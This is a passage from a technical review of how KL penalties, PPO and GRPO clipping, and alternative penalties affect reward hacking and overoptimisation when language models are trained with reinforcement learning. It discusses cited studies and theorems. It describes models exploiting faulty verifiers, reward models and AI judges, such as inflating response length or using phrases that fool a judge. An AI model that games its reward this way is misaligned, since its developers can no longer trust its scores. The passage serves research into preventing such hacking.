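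### A limit on distance, not direction

Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities at the penalised optimum as in the starting model, just as they do under the growth rule. So if an automatic test accepts some wrong answers along with correct ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same at the optimum as in the starting model, whatever the value of β.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how far real training departs from this prediction. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, using a test that also accepted certain wrong answers. The setup was small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers to a typical problem were wrong.

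When the test accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share to 2.5%. The test rejected the same answer on the other 63 problems, and because one network answers all the problems, those rejections made the answer less likely on every problem. A penalty with β at 0.3 brought the share back to its starting level and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

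When one wrong answer worked on every problem, the same sharing could have the opposite effect. Under GRPO without a penalty, the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points. Pulling the policy back towards the starting model would help in that case. A phrase that fools an AI judge on any prompt is this kind of exploit, while a gap in the tests for one programming problem is closer to the first case. The direction of these effects also depended on the learning rate, and the researchers have not tested them on a language model.

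Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove more generally that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. They assume a fixed test that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and training that follows the exact gradient. The penalised objective then never decreases, and the reward can't exceed 1. If the policy starts at the reference model and passes the test with probability p₀, its divergence therefore always satisfies

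KL ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of a hack can't differ from its starting value by more than √(KL/2).

At the usual penalty strengths, this limit is too loose to help. If p₀ is 0.4 and β is 0.1, it allows a divergence of up to 6 and a change in the hack probability of up to 1.73, although no probability can change by more than 1. For the limit to guarantee a change of at most ten percentage points, β would have to be at least 30.

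Their argument about direction uses two imaginary cases with the same test. The correct responses in each case are the errors that the test accepts in the other. The policy samples the same responses and receives the same rewards and penalty in both cases, so it makes the same updates. An update that makes these errors less likely in one case makes correct responses less likely in the other. Therefore, no penalty based only on the policy, the reference model and the test can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct responses.

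A KL penalty therefore can't be guaranteed to work on every possible task, though it could still work on a particular one, and it may well help if the starting model seldom hacks. To get a guarantee, developers would need other information about which accepted responses are correct, such as the results of auditing a sample.

### When the reward has extreme errors

The KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy could keep it low and still earn a high average reward by using an exploit very rarely, as long as each use earned an enormous reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the success of this strategy depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

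Suppose that under the reference model, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Responses that score above 1,000 then occur once in a million. A policy that produced them 1% of the time would raise its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that produced responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times would also gain at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the reward had a light tail instead, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), each of these shifts would require a divergence of about 10.

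Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the starting model, some policy can reach any reward target while staying within any limit on the KL divergence, however small. The proof covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality has a light tail, such a policy can have a very high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

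A companion theorem gives conditions under which weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average true quality without limit. It assumes that the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, that quality and error both have light tails, that quality has no upper limit, and that the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In the four-behaviour example, all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so there are no heavy tails. But the error is not independent of the gold reward, because the exploit has both the largest error and the lowest gold reward. Weakening the penalty reduced the average gold reward to 0.03.

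Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether heavy tails occur in practice. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points.

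The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. The problem cannot arise when the reward has a fixed maximum, as it does with most automatic tests and many AI judges. For these rewards, heavy tails matter less than errors that favour bad responses.

### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

If the main benefit of a KL penalty is to hold back rare exploits, a penalty that is harsher on rare behaviour might work better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence:

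χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

They assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation r across the starting policy's behaviour. They also assume that the new policy does nothing the starting policy would never do. Their theorem then gives a minimum for the gain in gold reward:

gold gain / σ_gold ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Here each gain is the improvement over the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. In the four-behaviour example r is 0.85, which gives these results for the three penalised policies:

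| β | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain in gold reward | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.025 | 6.34 | 877 | None | −0.35 |

From the second policy to the third, the KL divergence grows sixfold and the chi-squared divergence grows nearly three-hundredfold. The exploit is so rare under the starting model that it barely changes the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't protect against it. The guarantee disappears only because the chi-squared term becomes so large.

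The theorem uses the square root of the divergence. By that measure, a policy that always uses the exploit is about 16 times as far from the starting policy as one that always pads, compared with 4.3 times under KL. The penalty for always padding is small under either measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking as doing worse than the starting policy, so always padding would not count, because its gold reward of 0.5 is above the initial 0.38.

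In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the gold score. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Both were clearly better than no penalty, but the difference between them was smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27). The researchers used the gold score to choose each penalty's strength, and a developer may not have that score. Chi-squared penalties did seem to work over a wider range of strengths, which would make them easier to set.

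The choice of which probabilities the penalty compares matters more for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting policy in each decision by giving only slightly less insulin, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on individual decisions, the policy scored −73,400, about the same as the starting policy's −72,600. Penalising changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurred instead improved the score to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared.

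The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. A penalty that works well in ordinary RLHF may therefore not work as well for agents.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

Several recent training methods have no KL penalty, mostly where automatic checks supply the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning using PPO with rule-based rewards and no penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a GRPO-style method, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Ackermann and colleagues also cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and note that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training.

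The same *Wasserstein* paper also raises the more basic objection that a policy confined to a small region around the starting model still maximises the wrong reward within that region. It argues for improving the reward instead.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different KL penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. It also identifies a fault in a common way of estimating the penalty from sampled tokens. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the current policy gives it 0.1%. This token has a weight of about 6.2 in the exact gradient of the KL divergence, but the common estimate gives it a weight of 499. A few such tokens can dominate an update and destabilise training, so some poor results with KL penalties may come from the estimate rather than the penalty itself.

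Even a small, temporary penalty can help for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, started with a KL coefficient of 0.005, reduced it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removed it after 80. Accuracy was about 2% better than without a penalty. The unpenalised policy's outputs lost most of their variety within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled, while the penalised policy kept improving past step 100.

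## What do trust regions and ratio clipping limit?

A KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current batch of responses. This second limit can delay an exploit but can't rule one out, because the comparison resets with every batch and so controls how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves.

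### TRPO's constraint and PPO's clip

Writing responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from each batch. By the second update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. To correct for this, the algorithms weight each token by a probability ratio:

ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. A ratio of 1.3 means the token is 30% more probable under the current policy than under π_old. The correction becomes unreliable when the ratios are far from 1, so the algorithms are designed to keep them close to 1.

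Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this with an explicit constraint. It maximises the average of ρ · A, where A is the advantage, subject to

E[ KL(π_old ‖ π) ] ≤ κ

The average is over the positions in the text where the old policy chose a token, and κ is a small number that the developer sets. The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the trust region. TRPO needs an approximate second-order calculation to stay inside it, as Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, explain. PPO replaced the constraint with a simpler objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle:

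E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that range. A typical value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range, clipping changes nothing. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
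|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8 | None |

The gradient for a token is zero only when the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction given by the sign of its advantage. If the probability has moved the other way, the gradient remains and training can reverse the change. The rule is the same whether the advantage came from an error in the proxy reward or from a better answer.

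### How many batches an exploit needs

Suppose the first token of a response decides which behaviour the policy will follow, and that no batch can multiply a token's probability by more than 1.2. After n batches, a behaviour that started with probability p can have a probability of at most p · 1.2ⁿ. To reach 50%, it needs at least

n = ln(0.5 / p) / ln(1.2)

batches, rounded up. In the four-behaviour example, the rare exploit started at 0.1% and padding at 20%, so the exploit needs at least 35 batches and padding needs 6. The table compares this cap with a tighter one and with a TRPO-style constraint. The constraint's limit of 0.0046 is roughly the KL divergence that results when padding rises from 20% to 24%, the most that the first cap allows in one batch.

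| Limit on each batch | Batches for the exploit to reach 50% | Batches for padding to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 1.2 | 35 | 6 |
| Ratio of at most 1.1 | 66 | 10 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.0046 | 16 | 7 |

A cap on the ratio therefore delays the rare exploit much more than it delays padding. The KL constraint delays the exploit less than the cap does, because a rare token adds little to an average over all tokens. Under the KL constraint, the exploit could become more than seven times as common after the first batch.

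None of these limits stops either behaviour. Even if each batch can multiply the exploit's probability by at most 1.2, the exploit can go from 0.1% of responses to all of them in 38 batches. A strong enough KL penalty would have kept it rare however long training lasted.

These are also minimum times, because some batches may not contain the exploit and an update may stop well short of the cap.

### Why real changes can exceed the cap

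PPO doesn't enforce a cap of 1.2. Clipping removes a token's gradient only after its ratio has left the range, so one large update can carry the ratio far past the boundary. The ratio can also keep changing afterwards, because all tokens share the same network and updates for other tokens change this token's probability.

A token can become more probable because training makes the alternatives less probable. Suppose a policy chooses between an ordinary opening, with a probability of 99.9%, and one that begins an exploit. If the ordinary opening has a negative advantage, clipping doesn't remove its gradient until its probability has fallen by a fifth, to about 80%. By then, the exploit's probability would be about 20%, or 200 times its starting value of 0.1%.

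Clipping also applies to each token separately, while a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more probable, no ratio leaves the clipping range, but the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable. Clipping therefore restricts an exploit that depends on one unusual word more than it restricts a gradual change in style across a long answer.

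Clipping has no effect on the first update from each batch, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the batch and every ratio is 1. The learning rate and the size of the gradient determine how far that update moves the policy. If developers make only one update per batch, clipping never has an effect.

### Does clipping keep the KL divergence small?

Clipping doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence from either the old policy or the starting model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) explains that the policy can move far from the old one because, for a token with a positive advantage, the objective is flat once the ratio passes 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 5 gives the same objective value as a ratio of 1.2, so the objective doesn't push the ratio back down. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*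 (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence.

Rane and colleagues measured how far a small Llama model moved from the policy that generated each batch when they made four passes over the batch. They used PPO with ε at 0.2, which sets the clipping boundaries for the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. Late in training, the average size of the log ratio was roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so a token's probability had typically risen or fallen by a factor of 1.35 to 1.65, well outside those boundaries. Their GRPO runs moved even further.

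Drift from the starting model accumulates over many batches. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. We would expect this if the policy moved at a steady speed in one direction, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

In other training runs, clipping rarely takes effect. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that in its RLHF experiments, PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average, for every combination of dataset and base model. Removing clipping either made no difference or slightly improved performance. This comparison used reward curves, so it shows that clipping wasn't needed to raise the proxy reward, but it doesn't show whether clipping affected reward hacking.

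*Back to Basics* takes the low clipping rate as a sign that the policy changed slowly between updates. That is plausible, but a theorem from October 2026 supports only the reverse inference. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, assume that the average KL divergence of the old policy from the current one is at most κ. They prove that clipping is then active on a sampled token with a probability of at most

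√(2κ) / ε

The proof has three steps:

1. Clipping can be active only if the ratio differs from 1 by at least ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of |ρ − 1| divided by ε.
2. Under the old policy, the average of |ρ − 1| is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2).

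With ε at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that clipping is active at most 5% of the time when the KL divergence is 0.00005. This limit rises to 22% at a divergence of 0.001, and the theorem gives no useful limit at 0.02 or above.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the KL divergence can be large even when clipping is rare. Suppose a token that the old policy chose 2% of the time becomes a million times less probable, and the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion to make up the difference. Clipping could be active at most 2% of the time, because the other tokens' ratios are only about 1.02, yet the KL divergence would be about 0.26. A developer who wants to know how far the policy has moved should therefore measure the KL divergence directly. Many PPO implementations do this, and stop reusing a batch once the measured divergence passes a threshold.

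Su and colleagues also warn that a narrower clipping range isn't necessarily more cautious. For a fixed KL limit, their bound on the error that clipping introduces into the update scales as κ/ε², so it grows as the clipping range ε narrows. Their main theorem concerns convergence on a fixed reward, so it would apply equally to a policy learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### Replacements for clipping

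Two methods from 2026 replace clipping with smoother rules, and they differ in what happens to a token that has moved too far. Clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO), which Çağatan and colleagues introduced, subtracts a quadratic penalty:

ρ · A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (ρ − 1)²

With an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2, the slope of this objective is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, and zero at 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3 the slope is −0.5, so the update lowers the token's ratio back towards the range. PPO's slope would stay at 1 up to a ratio of 1.2 and be zero above it.

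The researchers tested CFPO in RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared it with RLOO, which used clipping and was otherwise the same. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here GPT-4.1, prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| | Starting model | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
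| AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 59.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% |
| Average of six general ability tests | 60.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

Responses grew longer as reward rose under clipping but stayed about the same length under CFPO. The uncorrected win rates were similar, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the difference. Correcting for length removed 60% of the clipped policy's win rate and 34% of CFPO's. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that CFPO's gains were genuine, but the loss of a third suggests that length, or something correlated with it, still helped.

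This is the best evidence that the form of a per-update limit can affect reward hacking. Removing the KL penalty changed the length-controlled win rates by less than one point under either method, so the update rule mattered more than the penalty in this experiment. However, the researchers compared the policies after the same training schedule, not at the same distance from the starting model. CFPO makes more conservative updates, so some of its advantage could have come from less total drift. It would have been useful to compare the CFPO policy with a clipped policy from earlier in training, at a similar distance from the starting model.

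In the maths experiments, CFPO's main benefit was stability. Çağatan and colleagues used each batch up to 16 times. With eight uses per batch, most of the base models trained with GRPO collapsed. CFPO remained stable at eight but broke down at 16 for two of the three model sizes. When both methods were stable, their accuracy was broadly similar, although CFPO did worse on grade-school maths with two of the base models. The two methods are equivalent with one update per batch.

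PPO-OR, the method that Rane and colleagues proposed, uses a squared margin on the logarithm of the ratio. The loss for each token is

[ max( 0, α − sign(A) · ln ρ ) ]²

With α at 0.2, the push on a token with a positive advantage shrinks steadily as its log ratio approaches 0.2 and is zero beyond that point. Unlike CFPO, the method doesn't pull the token back. The method also ignores the size of the advantage, which would remove the extra weight GRPO gives to a rare exploit's first success. A response that barely beats the average would also get as strong a push as a much better one.

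Rane and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model three times with each method. The average final reward rose from 0.195 with ordinary PPO to 0.500 with PPO-OR, but fell from 0.488 to 0.457 when they made the same change to GRPO. These scores came from the reward model used in training, which agreed with human choices only 60% to 61% of the time even on its own training data, so PPO-OR's higher score could reflect better answers or more successful exploitation of the reward model. The new loss also didn't consistently reduce the policy's drift, and Rane and colleagues identify cumulative drift as the main problem their method leaves unsolved.

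Another alternative is to enforce a proper trust region. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) replace clipping with a projection that limits the KL divergence at each token. They report faster and more stable training than with clipping, and higher final success rates in maths and coding. This is a clear improvement if the reward is accurate, but a better optimiser may exploit a faulty reward sooner.

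Limiting the direction of updates addresses reward hacking more directly than limiting their size, because a size limit doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of parameter change shifted much more in runs that developed hacking than in clean runs. They restricted the gradients to directions taken from a clean reference. In maths training, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance on the task.

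### Do these limits reduce overoptimisation?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's objective contains an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy, which makes the divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly. This implicit penalty seemed to them to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

One possible explanation is that an explicit penalty reverses changes that earn no reward, so a larger share of the divergence comes from exploiting the proxy's errors. A limit based on a recent policy doesn't reverse old changes, so it wouldn't have this effect. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they used mostly default PPO settings.

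Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, came to a different view of explicit penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese language model with PPO and found that the reward kept rising although neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. The responses also became longer and more predictable. The researchers then compared several ways of restraining the policy:

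- **Limiting rewards or advantages.** Normalising and clipping these values made training more stable for a while, but the policies showed signs that they would collapse if training continued.
- **An entropy bonus.** Rewarding varied output could keep training stable, but runs failed after a change of only 10% in one threshold.
- **A KL penalty.** With a coefficient of 0.05, this gave lasting stability, and the researchers recommended it over the entropy bonus.
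- **PPO's ratio clipping.** Changing the clipping range had little effect, and clipping did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did.

These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because training can be stable while the gold reward falls. The comparison of clipping ranges tracked training measures such as reward and KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Later results on KL penalties are also mixed. Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved most of their results with reward models and AI judges, while CFPO's results changed little without one.

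Zheng and colleagues found that response length and predictability changed in much the same way early in training under all the restraints they compared. They suspected that a bias in the reward model caused these changes. If so, the restraints affected how long training stayed stable but had little influence on which features the policy learned first.

No published experiment seems to have varied the clipping range and measured gold reward. Such an experiment would need several updates per batch, since clipping otherwise has no effect, and would need to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If a narrower range only slows training, it should not change the gold reward at a given divergence. It should raise that reward if Gao and colleagues' remark reflects a real benefit of limiting each update.

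## Does clipping favour what the model already does?

Some researchers argue that ratio clipping, besides slowing a policy down, favours tokens that are already likely, which would help common shortcuts whatever the reward. They studied this by rewarding responses at random. No response then earns more than another on average, so a consistent change in behaviour must come from something other than differences in reward. Random rewards did strengthen some common behaviours, but later experiments suggest that clipping isn't the main reason.

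### Better at maths after random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in maths. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

After training, the model also wrote programs more often as part of its working, without running them. The researchers call this code reasoning, and it appeared in 65% of responses before training and more than 90% afterwards. The reward did nothing to encourage code, but accuracy rose as the model used more of it.

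Lambert, a co-author, described other flawed rewards in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Rewarding only incorrect answers raised accuracy by 21.2 points, and rewarding any answer in a box raised it by 19.8 points. Both rewards depend on the response's content, so only the random reward shows what happens when the reward is independent of that content.

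Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic tests. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 maths contest.

### The upper-clipping bias

Shao and colleagues base their explanation on the limit that clipping puts on increases in a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, training stops pushing the probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token at 0.8 can therefore gain up to 0.16, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

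The limit is a 20% rise in probability for both tokens, but the unlikely token reaches it much sooner. Its odds need to rise by only about 20% to take it from 0.01 to 0.012, while the likely token's odds must rise sixfold, from 4:1 to 24:1, to take it from 0.8 to 0.96. A token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

This matters when the rewards are random, because upward and downward pushes would otherwise cancel on average. For a token with probability above 0.83, clipping can remove only downward pushes, so it can keep the probability from falling further but not from rising.

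Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping. Lambert reports that they got the results they had hoped for, with clipping making code reasoning more common and so raising scores. However, the paper by Shao and colleagues also reports occasional high-scoring runs without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain.

### Memorised problems and low starting scores

MATH-500 may be a poor test of whether Qwen models learned anything. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first 60% of each problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the problems on a newer benchmark, which suggests that the MATH-500 problems were in its training data.

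Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen's accuracy steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

Part of the original gain also came from a low starting score, because Qwen's base models do much worse when the official chat template surrounds the question. Training with random rewards largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

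Contamination and clipping are partly compatible explanations. If Qwen has memorised many answers, strengthening its usual behaviour will raise its score. That would explain why the change helped, but not why random rewards caused it.

### Do the gains depend on clipping?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attributed changes in accuracy under random rewards to the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which were designed to follow the true policy gradient, which is zero on average under random rewards. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

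These results point to a difference between PPO and GRPO, such as clipping or the way GRPO normalises rewards, but don't show which one. They are also hard to compare with the original experiment because Oertell and colleagues used different problems, shorter responses, half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested clipping more directly in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They kept Shao and colleagues' settings but told the model to put its final answer in a box. In repeated runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, roughly the opposite of what Lambert reported. Qwen's sensitivity to prompts may explain the disagreement.

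Chen and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the clipping bias. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens, and the unclipped part of the objective was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They conclude that the bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in different directions from one update to the next and mostly cancels. If the clipping correction were a seventeenth the size of the unclipped part but always pointed the same way, its accumulated effect would be as large after about 17², or 289, updates. A small bias could therefore matter over a long training run, although Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs show that accuracy can rise without clipping.

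They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. It made similar gains with clipping. QwQ-32B, from Qwen's developers, also improved, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of it.

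Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct responses an average of

n(G − n) / G

in total reward above the group average, compared with accurate rewards. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss equals everything that accurate rewards would have provided, so the average push towards correct responses is zero in both cases. The formula may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

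### How clipping lowers entropy

Although Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the source of the gains, they argue that it makes a policy more predictable. They measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y)

Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and it is highest when all responses are equally likely. The argument has four steps:

1. To a first approximation, entropy falls when likely responses have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises in the opposite case. Random rewards are unrelated to likelihood, so this approximation predicts no change.
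2. The approximation leaves out the size of the updates. Equal pushes in opposite directions cancel on average, but their effects on entropy may not.
3. Without clipping, the direction of the change depends on how lopsided the policy already is. With two possible responses, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it is above.
4. Clipping limits how far an update can raise an unlikely response. Those are the updates that spread the policy out, so limiting them lowers entropy.

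A small example shows the last two steps. Suppose a policy gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, so its entropy is 0.325. A random reward is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of the more likely response by 2.72. Assume also that clipping is a hard cap of 20% on any increase, though in practice it isn't.

| | Likely response after a push up | Likely response after a push down | Its average probability | Average entropy |
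|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 96.1% | 76.8% | 86.4% | 0.354 |
| Increases capped at 20% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 0.266 |

Clipping doesn't affect the push up, because going from 90% to 96.1% is a relative increase of only 7%. The push down would more than double the unlikely response's probability, so the cap limits that probability to 12%. On average, the likely response's probability falls without clipping and rises with it.

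When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, as predicted. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy didn't cause the gains.

A policy can also become more certain while becoming less accurate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. Its entropy fell slightly, while its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts instead, entropy rose and all three scores collapsed.

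### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. Soon after the developers switched to more selective data, which included similar maths problems, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. But at some later checkpoints, random rewards lowered average accuracy.

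Two further experiments help explain the gains. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the one after it on identical responses with identical random rewards. When both trained on one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9, so the difference must lie in the models. In the second, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. One checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. The instruction apparently brought out useful habits, which the random updates then strengthened.

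Clipping can't have contributed much to this. In the main experiments, only about 0.24% of steps had any token outside the clipping range. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no token left the range, and some of those runs still improved. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were new, although the models had been trained on similar ones.

### GRPO's bias towards likely solutions

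GRPO can favour likely responses even when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The trained model was more likely to prove a theorem in one or a few attempts, but with 512 attempts it did worse than the starting model because it had lost some of its variety.

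To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the starting model was to write them. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs and almost never raised that of the least likely, although all earned the same reward.

Clipping can't have caused this, because He and colleagues made only one update per batch and the first update is never clipped. They suspect the optimiser rather than GRPO's objective. The growth equation for ordinary gradient ascent would predict a similar pattern, since rare behaviours contribute little to each update.

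Extra updates from each batch reduced the bias. He and colleagues attribute this to likely proofs reaching the clipping limit first, so that later updates act on the unlikely ones. Shao and colleagues argue instead that unlikely tokens reach the limit first, so the direction of any clipping bias seems to depend on which responses training moves faster.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each version solved with 32 attempts during one pass. The "unlikeliness reward" gives rare correct proofs up to a third more reward than common ones.

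| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update per batch | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

All the modified versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong, but He et al. found that the stronger penalty alone did not substantially improve success over many attempts.

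### What this means for common shortcuts

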